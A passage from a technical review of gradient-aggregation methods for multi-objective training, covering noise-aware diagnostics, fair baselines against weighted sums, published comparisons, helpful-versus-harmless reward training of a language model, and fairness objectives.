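Dividing each coordinate of the update direction by the square root of the matching coordinate of $C$ before passing the direction to Adam keeps Adam's own divisor close to one.

MAdam corrects for outdated weights but doesn't restore the original geometry. In the example with constant gradients, $\sqrt{C}$ has the coordinates 0.2 and 0.6, so MAdam also moves against $(1, 1)$ and harms the second objective. On their own two-parameter test problem, Liu and colleagues found that MAdam removed most such reversals. Their analysis of the outdated weights assumes that the weights are independent of the gradients, but the weights $1/\lVert g_i \rVert$ depend on them.

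MAdam improved most results in the experiments, usually modestly. With equal task weights, average accuracy on the overlapping digits rose from 94.1% to 95.1%, and average error on a robot-arm problem with seven outputs fell from 10.99 to 10.00. With IMTL on street scenes, relative depth error fell from 74.2 to 61.8, but the segmentation score also fell, from 70.8 to 70.5. With CAGrad on face photographs, the error in estimated age rose from 8.28 to 8.61 years.

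Each step took 12% to 19% longer on the robot-arm problem. Memory is a bigger obstacle, since $m$ objectives require $m(m+1)/2$ running averages, each as large as the shared parameters, so ten objectives require 55 averages. The correction also has to start gradually. When Liu and colleagues applied it in full from the first step, the robot-arm error was 11.74, worse than with ordinary Adam.

### An Adagrad-style step size

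De Santis, Eichfelder and Porcelli (2026), in *Objective-Function Free Multi-Objective Optimization*, avoid changing the direction at all. Their method, MO-Adagrad, takes the minimum-norm direction $d_k$ and divides it by a single number:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \frac{d_k}{w_k}, \qquad w_k^2 = w_{k-1}^2 + \lVert d_k \rVert^2 .$$

Every coordinate has the same divisor, so no objective's first-order change can switch sign. The steps shrink automatically, and the method needs neither loss values nor a bound on the curvature. Without noise, De Santis and colleagues prove that the smallest $\gamma$ so far falls like $1/\sqrt{k+1}$. The constant in this rate can be very large because it grows exponentially with the initial loss gap divided by the curvature bound.

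MO-Adagrad reached a nearly Pareto stationary point on 89% of 124 two-objective problems, compared with 77% for a method that used the same direction but searched for its step size. The search method needed fewer evaluations when it succeeded. In further tests with 5%, 15% and 25% noise, MO-Adagrad's success rate hardly changed, and on most problems it ended closer to its noise-free solution than the search method did.

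These tests are easier than minibatch training in one respect, because the noise was proportional to each coordinate of the gradient and so vanished as a gradient approached zero. Minibatch noise usually remains when a gradient is near zero, and it then biases the minimum-norm direction in the way Zhou and colleagues describe.

One could also use the accumulated step size with the sum of normalised gradients. If noise keeps the length of that sum roughly constant, $w_k$ grows like $\sqrt{k}$, so the steps shrink like $1/\sqrt{k}$.

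### What to log

Noise distorts the usual diagnostics as well as the updates. It helps to compute the diagnostics every few hundred steps on large batches that the current update didn't use.

- Log each gradient's length, along with the inner product of two independent estimates of it. If the inner product is much smaller than the squared length, the gradient is mostly noise.
- Log the cosine between each pair of gradients. Independent noise pulls cosines towards zero. If the true cosine is −0.6 and the true gradient makes up a tenth of each estimate's length, the measured cosine is about −0.006, which hides a strong conflict.
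- Log each objective's first-order change, $g_i \cdot (x^{+} - x)$, using the parameters before and after the optimiser's step. A positive value means that the step made the objective worse. The gradient should come from a fresh batch. For a true gradient of length 0.01 and noise of length 1, a normalised step for that objective alone appears to improve it at the rate 1 on its own minibatch, but the true average rate is 0.0001.
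- Log $\gamma$, computed from large batches or averaged gradients and always in the same units. With two objectives whose true gradients are zero and whose noise has length 1, a minibatch estimate of $\gamma$ is about 0.7, so it can stay high long after training has reached a Pareto stationary point.

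## Testing whether balancing the gradients helped

Researchers can check logs of individual steps to see whether an update improved every objective to first order. To find out whether training produced a better model, they have to compare it with models trained in other ways, and the setup of that comparison can affect the result more than the aggregation rule does.

### What to compare

The test results should include every objective's final value on held-out data, alongside any average. One model is often better than another on some objectives and worse on others, and an average hides this.

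The natural baseline is a weighted sum of the losses, which needs only one gradient per step. Equal weights alone make a weak baseline, because each loss's influence then depends on its units. Training with several sets of weights gives a curve of trade-offs. If a new method's result lies beyond this curve, it has achieved a trade-off that the tested weights can't match, rather than just a different compromise on the curve.

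The baseline also needs as much tuning as the new method. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) followed the common practice of trying three learning rates, each ten times the last. They repeated this with nine different starting values and recorded the best result from each set of three. The standard deviation of these best results was 6 to 7 times that from changing the random seed. Running several seeds is therefore necessary, but not enough to make the comparison fair. Someone who tries ten learning rates for a new method and three for the baseline could find a "significant" difference between two identical methods.

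Researchers should choose settings on one set of data and report results on another. In a task with 40 attributes of face photographs, Xin and colleagues' weighted sum had an average error of 8.73% on the images used to choose settings and 9.23% on the test images. This half-percentage-point gap is larger than the test differences among the weighted sum, PCGrad (9.35%) and MGDA (9.53%).

Computing time matters too. When Xin and colleagues trained translation models, computing a separate gradient for each task cut the training speed from about 12 steps per second to about 5. At about that speed, they could train a network four times as deep with a weighted sum, and the deeper networks had better trade-offs for every weighting of the tasks. Unlike an aggregation rule, a deeper network also increases the computation needed to run the model after training.

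Tuning can take less compute with MGDA. Each trade-off curve took 54 training runs, to cover nine sets of weights at six learning rates. MGDA has no weights to tune, so it took six runs, each about 2.4 times as long, which is equivalent to about 14 of the shorter runs. This saves compute only for someone who will accept whatever compromise MGDA finds.

### An average over tasks already contains weights

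Papers often summarise a model by its average relative improvement over a baseline. For losses, this is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{B_i - f_i}{B_i} = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{f_i}{B_i},$$

where $B_i$ is the baseline's loss on task $i$ and $f_i$ is the new model's. Ranking models by $\Delta$ is the same as ranking them by a weighted sum of losses with weights $1/B_i$. The units cancel, but the weights depend on the baseline and on where each scale has its zero, as they do when we divide by the initial loss.

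Suppose a new model raises labelling accuracy from the baseline's 90% to 91% but also raises the error in estimated depth from 0.20 to 0.21. Accuracy has improved by 1.1% and depth error has worsened by 5%, so the average relative change is −1.9%. If we report labelling errors instead of accuracy, they have fallen from 10% to 9%, an improvement of 10%. The average is then +2.5%, and the same model appears better than the baseline instead of worse.

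Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) point out in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* that this kind of average assumes improvements on different measures should be weighted linearly. For street scenes, they avoided this average by choosing the best training epoch separately for each measure. However, the reported labelling and depth scores can then come from different epochs, so there may be no single model that achieves both.

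Xin and colleagues show how much the ranking of methods can depend on the weights used in evaluation. They compared MGDA, GradNorm and PCGrad on translation from English into French and Chinese. MGDA did best when French had 90% of the weight, but the other two beat it when the languages counted equally. A well-chosen weighted sum was at least as good as all three at every weighting.

### The dispute over weighted sums

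Papers that introduced new aggregation rules usually reported that the rules beat a plain or weighted sum, but results for the same method differed between papers. For the face photographs, Xin and colleagues found that MGDA's average error ranged from 8.25% to 10.82% across five papers, and that of weighted sums from 8.71% to 9.99% across four. Such large differences suggest that much of the improvement the papers attributed to their rules came from tuning and evaluation.

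In January 2022, Kurin and colleagues tested the simplest baseline, a sum in which every loss has weight 1. They gave it the standard protections against overfitting, such as stopping early and penalising large parameters, and tuned these for the other methods too. They compared the methods on images of two overlapping digits (ten runs per method), photographs of faces (three runs per method), street scenes, and simulated robot arms with 10 or 50 tasks. No method consistently beat the plain sum. On the face photographs, PCGrad took about 35 times as long per epoch as the plain sum. With 50 robot tasks, a run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad or MGDA.

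These results rule out large benefits more firmly than small ones, because three runs give wide confidence intervals. In the robot experiments, Kurin and colleagues changed the tasks' scales by normalising the rewards each time they sampled a minibatch. They attribute the plain sum's poor results in the original PCGrad paper to a lack of reward normalisation. Their experiments therefore suggest that normalising the rewards can replace balancing the gradients, not that scale is unimportant.

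Kurin and colleagues suggest that aggregation rules work partly by preventing overfitting. When they trained on face photographs without other regularisation, most aggregation rules overfitted later than the plain sum, which did about as well if training stopped earlier. Near the end of training, the sum of the task gradients was largest under MGDA and IMTL, so these methods had settled far from a minimum of the total loss. This fits their explanation, but we would also expect it if the methods had settled on a different compromise between the tasks.

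Xin and colleagues argued for this second explanation in September 2022. They translated English into French and one other language, and varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%, which has the same effect as varying the weights. They used a small network so that the languages would compete for its capacity. For French and Chinese, MGDA, GradNorm, PCGrad and IMTL all ended on the weighted sum's trade-off curve, and in most runs the weights they gave the two languages hardly changed during training.

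The aggregation rules did worse on French and Romanian. French had 41 million training examples and Romanian only 610,000, so overfitting on Romanian mattered more than competition between the languages. A split of about 30 to 70 gave the best test results on both languages at once. The aggregation rules found weights close to equal, and their models did clearly worse on new text.

The two studies disagree about how well equal weights work. In the street scenes, the labelling loss is about ten times the depth loss. Xin and colleagues found that labelling had a weight below 0.2 in most of the best weighted sums, whereas Kurin and colleagues found that equal weights did as well as any other method. Choosing a different epoch for each measure may explain part of the difference, since it makes a poor compromise between the tasks harder to see.

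Both studies tested IMTL's gradient rule, IMTL-G, which has the same direction as the sum of normalised gradients when there are two tasks, as in the translation and street-scene experiments. It did no better than a weighted sum in either study, though Kurin and colleagues applied it to gradients with respect to the shared layers' output rather than their parameters.

When Chen and colleagues introduced their MARIGOLD method in 2026, they stated that balancing gradients works better than balancing losses, both in theory and in practice. They use "balancing losses" to mean adjusting the weights during training according to the loss values, so their claim doesn't contradict the finding that fixed weights do well after careful tuning.

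### Trade-offs that a weighted sum can't reach

*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Yuzheng Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical argument for the other side. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites it for the claim that weighted sums are inherently limited in finding Pareto optimal solutions that balance the objectives.

A standard test problem, which Hu and colleagues use in their unified framework, shows how this can happen. Two agents have ideal points a distance of 2 apart, and each has the cost

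$$f_i = 1 - e^{-r_i^2},$$

where $r_i$ is the distance to the agent's ideal point. The midpoint is Pareto optimal and gives both agents a cost of 0.63. At agent 1's ideal point, the costs are 0 and 0.98, which have a lower average. Minimising the equally weighted sum therefore leads to a point close to one of the ideal points, where the costs are about 0.002 and 0.98. Other weights don't help. Only equal weights make the weighted sum of the gradients zero at the midpoint, and the weighted sum of the costs then has a maximum there along the line between the ideal points.

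Descent using the sum of normalised gradients follows the same path as it does for squared distances, so it can stop at the midpoint, which is the balanced solution. It stops there only if it starts equally far from both ideal points.

The result also depends on how we express the costs. If we replace each cost with the squared distance, which keeps each agent's ranking of outcomes the same, an equally weighted sum has its minimum at the midpoint. If no weights give a balanced result, a designer can therefore try transforming the losses before giving up on weighted sums.

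This argument is compatible with the 2022 experiments. It shows that some problems have good compromises that no weights can reach, but it doesn't show that such compromises are common when training large networks, or that aggregation rules find them. In Xin and colleagues' translation experiments, the aggregation rules found no point beyond the trade-off curve traced by varying the weights in the weighted sum.

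### Splitting one task into several objectives

More recent tests cover a wider range of problems. *Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model Learning* (Khosrowshahli, Park and colleagues, November 2026) covers models with one task but several loss terms. One is an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Its first loss measures reconstruction quality, and its second keeps the compressed codes close to a standard distribution. Another, the VQ-VAE, compresses images into a fixed set of codes and has three losses.

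The table compares several methods on these models and on a 100-class image classification task. The image models' score is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of reconstructed images are from those of real images, so lower is better. The gradient-normalised version of MGDA is the equiangular method.

| Test | Weighted sum | MGDA | Gradient-normalised MGDA | UPGrad |
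|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, 100 classes (accuracy) | 42.5% | 29.2% | 42.4% | 42.9% |
| Autoencoder, CelebA faces (FID) | 79.0 | 296.2 | 77.9 | 122.0 |
| Autoencoder, CelebA-HQ faces, squared error (FID) | 149.6 | – | 129.4 | 214.1 |
| VQ-VAE, CelebA-HQ faces (FID) | 27.2 | – | 372.4 | 26.9 |

The autoencoder has two losses, so gradient-normalised MGDA moves in the same direction as the sum of normalised gradients. The method made almost no difference on one set of faces but gave a useful improvement on the other. Normalising also cancels the weights the designers gave the losses. In the first autoencoder test, the loss on the codes had a weight of only 0.00025, but normalising gave it the same influence as the reconstruction loss. Gradient-normalised MGDA failed completely on the VQ-VAE, which has three losses.

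In the study's best-known autoencoder result, FID fell from 79.0 to 46.6 with another version of MGDA, which divides each gradient by the current loss instead of by the gradient's length. Khosrowshahli and colleagues found that its updates had the same direction as the weighted sum's throughout training, so the improvement came from the size of the updates and not from a better balance between the losses. It is unclear why the size mattered so much, since the Adam optimiser cancels most of the effect of multiplying the gradients by a constant. They kept the learning rate fixed at 0.001, so a weighted sum with a better learning rate might have done as well.

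In the classification test, every class had its own objective, and the most common class had 100 times as many training images as the rarest. Ordinary training reached an accuracy of 39.0%. Sampling the classes equally and adding their losses raised this to 42.5%, and replacing the sum with UPGrad raised it to 42.9%. Nearly 90% of the gain therefore came from giving every class equal weight, which needs no aggregation rule.

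With 10 classes instead of 100, the best of five versions of MGDA beat the class-balanced sum by 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points. But the best version wasn't the same each time, and choosing it from the test results exaggerates its advantage. The results are also averages over three seeds, with no measure of spread.

UPGrad's effect depended on which losses the model had. For a VQ-VAE trained on a large collection of photographs, UPGrad worsened the FID from 14.7 to 17.1. With two added losses for sharp edges, it improved the FID from 17.2 to 13.3. UPGrad guarantees that no objective gets worse to first order, but this guarantee doesn't cover quality measures, such as FID, that aren't among the objectives.

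The largest gain came in drug design. A model trained by reinforcement learning modified 1,000 molecules to meet three criteria, and the researchers compared adding up the three rewards with aligned multi-task learning (AMTL). AMTL replaces the gradients with perpendicular vectors of equal length and adds them. If the gradients are already perpendicular, the result points in the same direction as the sum of the normalised gradients.

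| Criterion | Summed rewards | AMTL |
|---|---|---|
| Low fat solubility | 71.8% | 94.2% |
| Easy to synthesise | 77.9% | 72.6% |
| Binds strongly to the target protein | 47.1% | 72.9% |
| All three | 23.5% | 54.1% |

The share of molecules that met all three criteria more than doubled, although slightly fewer were easy to synthesise. This share is a good measure because a molecule that fails one criterion is of little use, however well it does on the others. But the baseline added the rewards without tuning their weights. Binding was its weakest criterion, and a larger weight on binding might have closed part of the gap.

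Khosrowshahli and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the methods with an optimally tuned weighted sum or give all methods equal computing budgets. Aggregation added 25% to 28% to the autoencoder's training time and 63% to 64% to the VQ-VAE's. They recommend starting with a tuned weighted sum and trying aggregation rules only if its trade-offs are unsatisfactory. Conflict between gradients alone doesn't justify switching, because the weighted sum's trade-off may be the one the designer wants.

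### Language models trained on several rewards

Developers often train a language model with one reward for helpful answers and another for harmless ones. Refusing every request is harmless but unhelpful, so the two rewards can conflict. Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization (GAPO), the method of Li and colleagues, replaces each reward's gradient with

$$\frac{g_i}{\lVert g_i \rVert^{p}}$$

and then takes the shortest vector among the weighted averages, as MGDA does. If every reward gets a positive weight, each one improves at a rate proportional to $\lVert g_i \rVert^p$. For $p = 0$ this is MGDA, with equal rates. For $p = 1$ and two rewards, it is half the sum of the normalised gradients.

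Li and colleagues also test $p = 2$. In the running example, this gives a direction 41.2 degrees from the first gradient, the same as PCGrad's. The two methods agree whenever two gradients conflict, because both make the rates proportional to the squared lengths, so the rewards' units affect the direction again. Li and colleagues argue for favouring long gradients because these belong to objectives that still need work, but Wu and colleagues found in experiments with several tasks that long gradients are an unreliable sign of this.

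To save memory, GAPO uses only the last layer's gradients, so the guarantee that a small step improves both rewards doesn't cover the rest of the network.

Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives the average scores on the test prompts of the dataset they trained on.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Share of harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
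| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness reward only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| Harmlessness reward only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, $p = 1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, $p = 2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

Normalising gave higher scores than MGDA on both rewards, with the larger gain in harmlessness. But the scores come from the same reward models that guided the training, so higher scores don't necessarily mean better answers. Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to compare each method's answers with the starting model's, using 129 prompts for helpfulness and 83 for harmlessness. GAPO with $p = 1$ did well on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and much better than with $p = 2$. With 83 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points, so small differences are weak evidence.

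A second version, P-GAPO, multiplies each normalised gradient by a chosen preference and adds the results. Li and colleagues compared it with a weighted sum of rewards, using preferences of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for helpfulness. P-GAPO mostly did better at 0.4 and 0.6, and the weighted sum did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. The same preference can have different effects in the two methods, because the weighted sum applies it to rewards and P-GAPO applies it to gradients of length one. With two objectives and unequal preferences, P-GAPO has no resting point unless a gradient vanishes, so the trade-off it reaches depends partly on when training stops.

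Other recent methods normalise the rewards instead of the gradients. *GDPO* and *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, described earlier, standardise each reward within the group of answers to a prompt and then add them. To see how this relates to normalising gradients, let $s_j$ be the gradient of the log-probability of answer $j$, and let $A_{kj}$ be its standardised score on reward $k$. Leaving aside the other details of each algorithm, reward $k$ contributes

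$$g_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} A_{kj}\, s_j$$

for a prompt with $n$ answers. The squares of the standardised scores add up to $n$ for every reward. If the vectors $s_j$ are perpendicular and equally long, every reward's gradient for that prompt therefore has the same length, and adding the standardised rewards is the same as adding normalised gradients. In practice the vectors are not exactly like this, so the lengths differ somewhat.

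Standardising rewards takes much less compute, because the program can add the scores first and compute a single gradient. Like normalising minibatch gradients, it has the weakness of removing the scale before averaging over prompts. *Quark Medical Alignment* avoids this by using fixed standard deviations, which amounts to a weighted sum with fixed weights.

### Fairness between groups and between people

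The objectives in these tests are tasks, classes of images, properties of molecules and scores from reward models. None represents what a particular person stands to gain or lose. The income-prediction test by Hu and colleagues, which uses the Adult dataset, comes closest.

Besides the loss for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, the network has two fairness objectives. One is the gap between two groups, such as men and women, in the share of high earners the network correctly identifies. The other is the gap in the share of lower earners it wrongly classifies as high earners. The table gives averages over four seeds.

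| Method | Accuracy | Gap among high earners (points) | Gap among others (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGDA | 75.7% | 61.0 | 7.6 |
| Nash-MTL, rescaled | 76.2% | 59.0 | 7.1 |
| UPGrad | 77.7% | 62.4 | 7.0 |
| Average gradient, projected to avoid conflict | 79.0% | 54.0 | 6.2 |

The projected average did best on all three measures. But about three quarters of the people in the dataset earn $50,000 or less, so a program that predicted this for everyone would be about as accurate as MGDA and would have both gaps at zero. The Pareto stationarity measure $\gamma$ went to zero for all four methods, so a network can be close to Pareto stationary and still treat the groups very differently. Hu and colleagues ran the test to check this convergence, not to rank the methods, and did not include a weighted sum.

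The test measures one kind of fairness, equal error rates, because the designers made it an objective. It doesn't show whether the aggregation rule treats the groups fairly, since neither group has an objective of its own. Equal error rates also don't show how much an error harms the person it affects.

The language-model tests are even further from measuring fairness between people. P-GAPO's "user preferences" are numbers the researchers chose, and no users took part. Each reward model also combines many annotators' judgements into one score, so their disagreements disappear before any rule combines the gradients. The budget-voting experiment involved people, but it measured whether their votes converged, not what anyone gained or lost from the outcome.

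A direct test would have to measure people's stakes separately from the votes or gradients, for example by asking how long they would queue to get each outcome. Researchers could then compare each person's gain or loss under the sum of normalised gradients and under a weighted sum. The two rules should disagree most when a minority has much more at stake than the majority, so those cases would be the most informative.
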